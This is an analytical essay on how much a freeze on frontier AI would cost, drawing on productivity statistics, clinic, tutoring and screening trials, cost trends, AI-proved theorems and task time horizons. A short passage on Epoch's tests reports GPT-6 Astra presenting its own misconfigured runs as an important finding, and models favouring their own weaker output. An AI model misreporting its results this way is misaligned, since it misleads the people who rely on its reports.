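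Official quarterly productivity figures are easy to misread because they jump around. On November 5, the US government reported that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in nonfarm businesses but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The 3.6 percent rate means a rise of about 0.9 percent within the quarter. Over the full year, nonfarm productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average for the current business cycle, which the Bureau's revisions early in 2026 had put at 2.2 percent a year.

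A longer comparison looks better for AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that productivity grew by about 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 and by 2.4 percent a year since 2022. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson took the strong growth of 2025 as a sign that the economy was moving into the J-curve's "harvest phase", according to *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026). CSIS considers the data too thin to credit AI, and Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. Productivity has grown by 2.1 percent in the year since then, no faster than the average it would have to beat to strengthen Brynjolfsson's case. He could still be right, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without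 AI.

Spending on AI can also raise GDP before anyone has done anything useful with it. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that building data centers has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. The spending is enormous, but most of the equipment is imported, and imports don't add to GDP. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6 percent. This estimate excludes productivity gains from using AI. Furman, who ran President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, believes those gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

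### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people "should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are still working, and Narayanan's slides cite projections that the profession will grow for decades.

Hinton's prediction about the software was much closer to right than his prediction about jobs. As Pierson noted, programs now match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis. Narayanan doubts that radiologists still have jobs because of some identified skill at which they outperform AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors, perform some procedures and are responsible for their mistakes.

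Suppose a radiologist spends 40 percent of the day reading images and AI halves that time. The radiologist can then handle 25 percent more patients. If faster, cheaper results lead doctors to order 25 percent more scans, hospitals need as many radiologists as before.

The number of radiologists is a poor measure of what patients have gained, though. The profession could grow whether AI catches thousands of cancers that people would have missed or does nothing at all. Waiting times, missed tumors and the cost of a scan would be better measures. Delaying frontier AI makes little difference to a hospital that lacks only the budget for the software. But if the software reads only chest X-rays, or makes more mistakes on images from an unfamiliar scanner, the hospital might need a more capable model.

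### When benefits come at deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor sum up their thesis in the guide: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." They conclude that people should worry less about how fast capabilities improve and concentrate on how AI is used. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly agrees that the pace of adoption determines how soon AI's effects arrive.

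Benefits come at deployment, but delaying frontier models can still delay them. If people start adapting to a model only when it appears, a later release pushes back all of that work. The delay has little effect on benefits only if most of the adapting can be done with the models people already have. Some of it clearly can. Narayanan recommends investing in what he calls the complements of automation, such as training workers, digitizing records and building energy infrastructure, none of which requires the next model. But much of the work of learning how far to trust a particular system starts again when the system changes.

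Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their position with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces STABL, a research organization meant to take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the bottlenecks. They criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to sweep the bottlenecks away. They also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which are safer than human drivers.

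They accept that clinical trials limit what AI can do for patients, but call this the starting point of the analysis and ask how to speed up testing. They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capabilities. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but don't estimate what would be lost if frontier development slowed.

In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They now take it seriously enough to measure it, although in their first tests AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote.

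### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these were curious early users, that the next doubling took about a year, and that two months is too short for anyone to change how they work. They concede that instant access removes one of the old delays and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. The effect may be more than slight, because more than half of Americans were using generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, and that many people can't all be early enthusiasts.

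A second argument is that AI agents could fit into existing jobs. A company that hires an analyst provides a login and a list of tasks, and the analyst works with the same documents as everyone else. An agent that can do this would need far less reorganization than an electric motor did, though companies would still have to decide what it may see, who checks its work and who is responsible for its mistakes. But factory owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor also avoided reorganizing, which is why they gained so little. Agents might therefore bring a quick first gain, and a larger one only after companies redesign the work.

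The argument most relevant to delay is that more capable AI may help install AI. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. If AI could write the connections to old databases, train the staff and draft the new procedures, customers would adapt faster as models improved. Suppose human engineers would take from 2026 to 2036 to install an existing scan-reading program in every clinic, and a model due in 2028 could do the remaining eight years of work in two. Every clinic would have the program in 2030. If the model came a year late, seven years of work would remain, and the AI would finish it nine months later than if the model had come on time. The one-year delay would have a pass-through of 0.75, even though the program already exists.

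AI can speed up only the parts of adaptation that consist of work. It can draft a new liability law in minutes, but legislators still have to agree on it, and a union may not want to negotiate any faster.

Some critics think the comparison with earlier technologies is mistaken. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct and that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI a normal technology. If that is right, forty years of factory electrification are no guide to how long the later stages of AI's effects will take. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

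### Slow institutions or unreliable models

People may be slow to use AI because their institutions change slowly or because the models still make too many mistakes. Better models directly fix only the mistakes. Suppose a professional needs 60 minutes to write a report. AI produces a draft in seconds, checking it takes c minutes, and with probability p the draft is so bad that the professional has to start again. The average time saved is then

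60 − c − 60p

The table compares two models in two offices, one where a careful check takes 20 minutes and one where a rule requires a 50-minute review of anything AI has written.

| | Model fails half the time | Model fails one time in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20-minute check | 10 minutes saved | 34 minutes saved |
| 50-minute review | 20 minutes lost | 4 minutes saved |

Under the 50-minute rule, even a model that never failed would save only 10 minutes, so it would be a mistake to assume that both offices ignore the weaker model because it is unreliable.

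Researchers could test whether the model or the workplace is delaying the benefits by changing one at a time. If two hospitals use the same software and only one benefits, the difference lies in the hospitals. If an office's output jumps within weeks of a new model's release, with the same staff and rules, the old model was probably holding it back. Changing the rules while keeping the same model would test whether the rules were the obstacle. Product design can also matter, separately from the model and the workplace. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between quick and slower models, and use of the slower ones rose dramatically, although people had been able to select such models for almost a year.

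In practice the causes are often mixed. The office may have its 50-minute rule because earlier models made many mistakes, and it might relax the rule after a year of good results from a better model. In that case, delaying frontier development would also delay relaxing the rule. Conversely, a model can seem unreliable only because nobody has connected it to the patient's records.

The type of work probably matters too. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Where a computer can check the answer, as with much programming, mistakes do little harm and slow adoption is more likely due to the organization. In open-ended work such as legal strategy, the models may still be the main obstacle, so delaying frontier development would do more harm. In the example, if the better model comes a year late, the office with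 the 20-minute check loses 24 minutes on every report it writes that year, compared with four minutes for the office with the 50-minute rule.

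## What existing models could still deliver if the frontier stood still

If frontier development stopped tomorrow, people would keep the models they have and could go on finding better uses for them. Charlie_Guthmann used a similar thought experiment to ask about the economic cost of a pause. In it, everyone can download the weights of Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra (the billions of numbers that training produces), but nobody trains a more capable model. How much less would the economy grow over one year, five years or longer?

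Teams in this world could still change a great deal. They could fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further for a particular job, with perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power each year. They could also improve everything around the model, as these examples from an imaginary clinic show:

| What could still improve | Example in a clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Harness | Software that checks every prescription without waiting for a doctor to ask |
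| Fine-tuning | Further training on the country's treatment guidelines |
| Connections to other software | Direct access to laboratory results |
| Workflow | A rule about who acts on the model's warnings, and how fast |
| Running costs | Storing the parts of a request that are the same for every patient |

They couldn't do much to change the model's general ability, which comes mostly from its original training. If a model can't identify which of its findings matter, connecting it to more databases won't help.

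The line between improving a model and making better use of an existing one isn't sharp, though. In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that people found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 so useful in late 2025 mainly because the company had improved Claude Code, its harness for programming. To users, a better harness can look just like a better model. Fine-tuning can also teach a model narrow skills it lacked, so some capabilities would still improve even if the frontier stood still.

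More people could use the models, too. In Gan's main scenario, a lab spends half its computing power on capability research, and giving that half to customers would double what they can use. Newer chips would add to this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If companies kept buying chips at that pace, a frozen model could do several times as much work after a year.

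### The capability overhang

The capability overhang is the gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value most people, businesses and countries get from them. Any benefit within this gap has a pass-through of 0, because a frontier delay doesn't take away the model it needs.

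To measure the overhang, OpenAI compares typical ChatGPT users with power users, who may pay for the same subscription but do far more with it. It also compares countries by how many reasoning tokens their people use, the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem. Leading countries use three times as many as those that use the fewest. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI can't see how much people use its competitors' models, and that its figures don't show that heavier use makes a country more productive.

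Like surveys of adoption, token counts don't measure how useful the work is. Power users may also be getting much less out of a model than they could, so the comparison may understate the overhang. OpenAI earns more when people use ChatGPT more, so it has a reason to describe light use as a missed opportunity.

Thompson thinks the AI companies have a different commercial interest in pacing. He believes their worries about safety are sincere, but that pacing would also give them time to deal with overhangs that formed while models improved so quickly. He is not neutral either, because he rejects the case for pacing on other grounds, and a large overhang supports his suspicion that the companies would gain from it.

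His evidence that existing models can do much more is partly personal. Over a few months he started several software projects with AI agents, finished a few, and found that he could build his own harness, though with difficulty. Few people have his motivation, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told him that the company runs models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others in a single harness. So work on harnesses doesn't depend on the companies that train frontier models, and could continue if they stopped training.

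Neither OpenAI nor Thompson measures what people would gain from using existing models well. Measuring this requires giving a model to some people and not to others, then comparing the results. A few research teams have done this in clinics and schools, with AI that was behind the frontier by the time they published.

### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical education and a year's internship. Penda had software with fixed rules that covered only a few common conditions. It had helped raise compliance with some national guidelines from 40 percent to more than 90 percent. According to OpenAI, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw after ChatGPT came out that a language model could check decisions about many more conditions.

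Penda introduced its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Officers had to click a button to get advice. They used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits, and often ignored correct advice. Penda redesigned the tool, and since January 2025 it has checked the patient's record in the background while the officer works. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer has to read a red warning before continuing.

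*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the new version. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The effect grew once Penda actively encouraged officers to use the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

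The study has two weaknesses. Physicians judged the written notes, and a tool that prompts officers to write more may improve the notes more than the care. Several authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model GPT-4o powered the tool.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had the tool. The trial randomly assigned 52 of Penda's clinical officers to get the tool and 51 to work without it. The officers saw 9,691 trial patients between April and July 2025, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

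Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics and officers, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more, so the trial doesn't show that patients recovered better, though it makes a large effect unlikely. As in the earlier study, experts rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher.

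For the 1,000 red warnings that the trial's reviewers examined, getting officers to act on good advice would have made more difference than improving the advice with a more capable model. The reviewers judged 92 percent of the warnings safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent, and not at all in 23 percent. The reviewers thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

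A stronger model might still have caught mistakes that GPT-4o missed, which wouldn't show up in a review of GPT-4o's warnings. Officers might also have trusted a stronger model more. But Penda had reason not to use the most capable model it could get, because models that reason at length took too long to answer. Officers can't easily act on advice that arrives after they have explained the treatment to the patient. Faster chips could make these existing models quick enough to use.

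The choice of outcome also limited what the trial could find. Treatment succeeded for about 98 percent of patients without AI, so even a perfect tool could have prevented failure in only about one patient in 50. Agweyu and colleagues would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. Penda's quality checks were already unusually good, so a public clinic without them might gain more from the tool.

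Penda did need a language model, and a freeze in 2021 would have left its officers with the old rules. If the freeze came in 2026 instead, they would still have GPT-4o and every stronger model released since, and most of the work of getting officers to heed the advice would remain.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and screening in Sweden

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) describes a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, that used AI weaker still by today's standards. For six weeks in mid-2024, secondary school students used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in after-school English sessions guided by teachers. The researchers randomly chose which interested students could attend.

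The students who attended scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Across the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations. The World Bank's researchers equate this with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, a comparison that partly reflects how little students there usually learn in a year.

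The other students got no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of six more weeks of supervised English practice. Sessions with a teacher and a textbook might have produced part of the gain. The trial also can't show whether the gain lasts.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, more than a year before the first session. To offer the same program elsewhere, a school needs computers, a reliable connection and teachers who know how to run it, and none of these depends on a new frontier model. A better model might let students learn with less help from a teacher, which would matter most where teachers are scarce. The trial did not test this, because every group had a teacher.

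Sweden's MASAI trial, the strongest of the three, tested AI in breast-cancer screening among more than 100,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program scored the risk of cancer in each image and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. The program was trained specifically on mammograms and was unrelated to frontier language models.

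Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings. But finding more cancers isn't always good for patients, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, often because radiologists missed them earlier.

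Women screened with AI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 for women screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that using AI with fewer readings was no worse than the usual method. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died, and it tested one program in one country's screening system.

Radiologists screened the women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. Most of that time was spent following each woman for two years and analyzing the results, which a better AI program in 2023 would not have shortened. Women in the AI group whose cancers the radiologists caught benefited at once, but everyone else had to wait for a screening service to trust the evidence, buy the program and change how its radiologists work.

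In all three trials, the AI existed before the researchers began, and the remaining work was design, training, integration and follow-up. The trials show that existing AI can still deliver real benefits, at least for learning English and finding cancers. They don't show how large a share of AI's promised benefits it could deliver, because researchers choose to test AI where they think it is already good enough.

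### Work that today's best models still fail

One way to gauge the overhang is to give the best existing models ordinary work and check whether an employer would accept the result. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standard they apply to one another's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

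The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of what went wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into it that the point was lost.

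Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

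A model that scores 82 percent may save less than 82 percent of the time a task takes, because someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, and the missing 18 percent may be the hardest part. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why AI's economic effects lag behind its benchmark scores. People save a little time when a model is nearly good enough, and much more once they can stop redoing its work. In October, Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

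If the frontier stood still, people might still have to do the other tasks, depending on why the models failed at them. Some of the faults look fixable without a new model. A harness could check that an experiment's settings allow the models to answer, and make a model try several times before settling on a result. Choosing between those attempts is harder, because a model that rates its own weak work above someone else's better work is a poor judge of which attempt to keep.

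New models help with some of this. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable gained 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, a gain that a freeze in October would have prevented. Astra gained nothing between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Epoch's research involves more judgment than many office jobs, so its results probably understate what existing models could do elsewhere.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, tried Fable 5.2 before its release and judged it more favorably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds that it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He says these gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. They may also be harder to fix from outside the model, because a programmer can write a check for a false citation more easily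 than for poor judgment.

### Would a frozen model keep getting cheaper?

Existing models could also spread to more uses if they became cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. An OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

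The questions became cheaper to answer because a new model could answer them, not because OpenAI made the old one 725 times cheaper to run. Ruby on Rails (2026), which tests models on programming tasks, found a similar but smaller saving from a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at about half the cost, though each task was run only three times. So how much of the 13-fold fall would still occur under a freeze depends on which new models the freeze allows.

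Under a loose freeze, companies could still train new models as long as these were no more capable than the best existing ones. Most of the fall in cost could therefore continue for a while. A small model that matched Fable 5.2 at a twentieth of the cost would be allowed, and companies would have a strong reason to build one, since they could no longer compete on capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier. If that held, people could run something like today's best models at home by late 2027.

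Guthmann's freeze is stricter, since it allows only fine-tuning, but cheaper chips would still bring costs down. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computing, so a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI implies that computing gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year (roughly the sixth root of 13). Better software for running models would lower costs further. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a total fall of five- to tenfold each year, and attributes a roughly threefold fall to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. But the gains from better algorithms come partly from new models that need less computing, and a strict freeze would leave only the gains from better ways to run old ones.

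The cost of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time. In Roodman and Bye's data, it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that a company can charge extra while it has no competition. In Guthmann's thought experiment anyone can run the model, so this premium would disappear quickly, giving a one-time drop in cost.

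For a job that costs $100 to run today, the different rates would mean:

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold (cheaper computing only) | $67 | $44 |
| 4.7-fold (performance levels two years old) | $21 | $4.50 |
| 13-fold (average) | $7.70 | $0.59 |

A strict freeze would probably put the cost somewhere between the first two rows, since the 4.7-fold rate is partly due to new models. Prices could rise if investors stopped covering the AI companies' losses. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggests that these losses account for part of the fall in prices so far.

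Running costs matter much more for some uses than for others. In the Kenyan trial, the model cost 4 cents per patient, and the AI group's antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient, so making the model 13 times cheaper would hardly affect Penda's decision to use it. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Existing models may be able to do these tasks, but nobody uses them for that, and a slower fall in costs would leave this part of the overhang unused for longer.

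Cheaper answers also don't reduce the cost of human checking. If an accountant spends $50 worth of time reviewing a report that costs $5 to generate, generating it for free would cut the total cost by only 9 percent.

### What full use of existing models would be worth

Nobody has produced a sound estimate of how much existing models would add to the economy if everyone used them as well as possible. Anthropic made the closest attempt in November 2025, estimating that universal adoption of the models then available would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years. Output per hour would then be about 20 percent higher than otherwise.

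For this estimate, Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations and judged how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimate leaves out the time people spent checking or correcting the work after the conversation ended, which in the Epoch tests could be most of the work. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude. But models have become much better since then, so the true figure for late 2026 could be above or below 20 percent.

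The gain in output per hour from existing models depends on the share of working time in which they could help and how much they would help, and no one has measured either. Output per hour would rise by 2.5 percent if they made a quarter of all working hours 10 percent more productive, and by 20 percent if they made half of all hours 40 percent more productive. The field trials in Benin City and Sweden don't narrow this range, because they measured test scores and cancers found, which can't be converted into a share of GDP.

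Guthmann wanted to know how the loss from a freeze would grow over time, and we can see this even without knowing the total. Suppose that full use of existing models would add 10 percent to output, and that people would get there at a steady pace over ten years. Suppose also that without a freeze, each year's new models would make a further 2 percent possible, and would also take ten years to adopt.

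| Years after the freeze begins | Gain from existing models | Further gain lost to the freeze | Share of the total gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 52% |

In the first year of a freeze on frontier development, most of the gain from AI would have come from existing models anyway, because hardly anyone would have had time to adopt new ones. The loss then grows faster than the length of the freeze, as more and more models that would have been built are not. After ten years, people have already got what they can from existing models, and output gets no further boost from AI until someone trains a better one.

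The loss from a freeze depends heavily on how much new models would have added. If each year's models made 0.5 percent more output possible, the freeze would eliminate 22 percent of the total gain over ten years. If they made 5 percent more possible, it would eliminate 73 percent, and a third of the gain would already be missing after the first year.

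## Benefits that do wait for more capable models

A freeze does the most harm where new models can do things that older ones couldn't, however well people used them. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where AI settled three famous problems between November 20 and December 4, 2026.

### Three proofs in two weeks

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the function's zeros lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. If it is true, the count of primes stays as close as possible to its expected value, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude. He describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove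 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, but no paper. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four checks: that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several independently written programs did the last check. One took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

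On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number, the determinant and the permanent. Both multiply together one entry from each row and column, in every possible combination, and add up the products. The determinant first gives half of the products a minus sign, which allows a shortcut, so a computer needs only a few thousand steps for a 20-by-20 table. The best known methods for the permanent need millions, and the number roughly doubles with each extra row. The proofs show that the additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must eventually outgrow every fixed power of the table's size, so no shortcut can make it as easy as the determinant. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that both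 proofs come with Lean versions.

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture turned out to be false. In six papers dated December 4, an unreleased OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

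In the date model, nearly everything except the capability was ready early. Lean has existed since 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Mathlib has contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis since at least 2025, when Loeffler and Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard published the four checks only eight days before the proof appeared, but Lean users could have worked them out at any time. Checking the proof took one day and didn't require a trial, a factory or a regulator's approval. If the capability had come a year later, the proof would probably have been delayed by about a year too, because mathematicians without that capability had already tried for 167 years.

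This assumes that a better model made the difference. The companies may also have spent far more computing power on these problems than anyone had before, and an older model might have succeeded with the same effort. Testing this would require giving an older model the same computing power and guidance. Still, many able people had tried for decades, and three such results in two weeks are easier to explain by better models than by a sudden interest in famous problems.

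A pause by one company would have mattered less than a delay of the whole frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so mathematicians would have had the theorem that day even if only one of them had stopped work months earlier.

### What the theorems are good for

Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The result applies to testing whether a large number is prime, which encryption software does when it makes keys. Mathematicians have known for decades that if the generalized hypothesis is true, a number n that passes a simple test with every base up to 2(ln n)² must be prime. For a 1,024-bit number, a common size in encryption, that means about a million tests. Software instead runs the test with a few dozen random bases. With 40 bases, the chance of wrongly accepting a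 given number is less than one in a trillion trillion. The new proof guarantees that the longer method is correct, but nobody has a reason to switch to it.

VP ≠ VNP has even less direct use, since it rules out a fast method that nobody had. The larger benefits would come from applying the ideas in these proofs elsewhere, which requires understanding them. Two days after Alpöge's release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody yet understood the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that a version of only 76,000 lines followed on November 25, which should be easier to study. Understanding the proof is a serial lag, so that work would have started a year later if the proof had come a year later. But even with a pass-through near 1, the delay would have made only a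 tiny difference for years to people who aren't mathematicians.

### Longer tasks in software

Computers can check much of a programmer's work too, and programs reach users far sooner than theorems do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in software by the length of task that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

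p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, and k measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. It can also be unreliable on shorter tasks. If k were 0.8, it would succeed at least four times in five only on tasks that take a person less than about five hours.

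In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had found the same pace and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but no clear slowdown had appeared by November.

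The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that systematic errors in the measured human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but would change the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size would change the date when models reach a given horizon by about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

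### Did coding agents cross a threshold?

A small gain in reliability can make a large difference to long tasks. If a task consists of many steps and any mistake ruins it, the chance of finishing is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself once per step:

| Success on each step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
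| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

An agent does better if it can notice and undo its mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes. So people might ignore agents for years, then use them constantly after a small further improvement. Many thought this had happened in late 2025, when programmers found Claude Opus 4.5 very useful.

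The time horizons show fast growth but no obvious leap. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, took this as a sign that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to that forecast but was measured on different tasks.

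Use of agents grew much faster than their time horizons. At OpenAI, the median research employee's agents generated 124 times as much text by late summer 2026 as in December 2025, according to Long Yue (2026) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Output therefore doubled roughly every five weeks, while METR's trend implies that horizons grew only about fivefold in that time. But the growth took many months. At the start of 2026 the median researcher still used agents little, and until June the agents' total running time was shorter than the researchers' own working time. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked.

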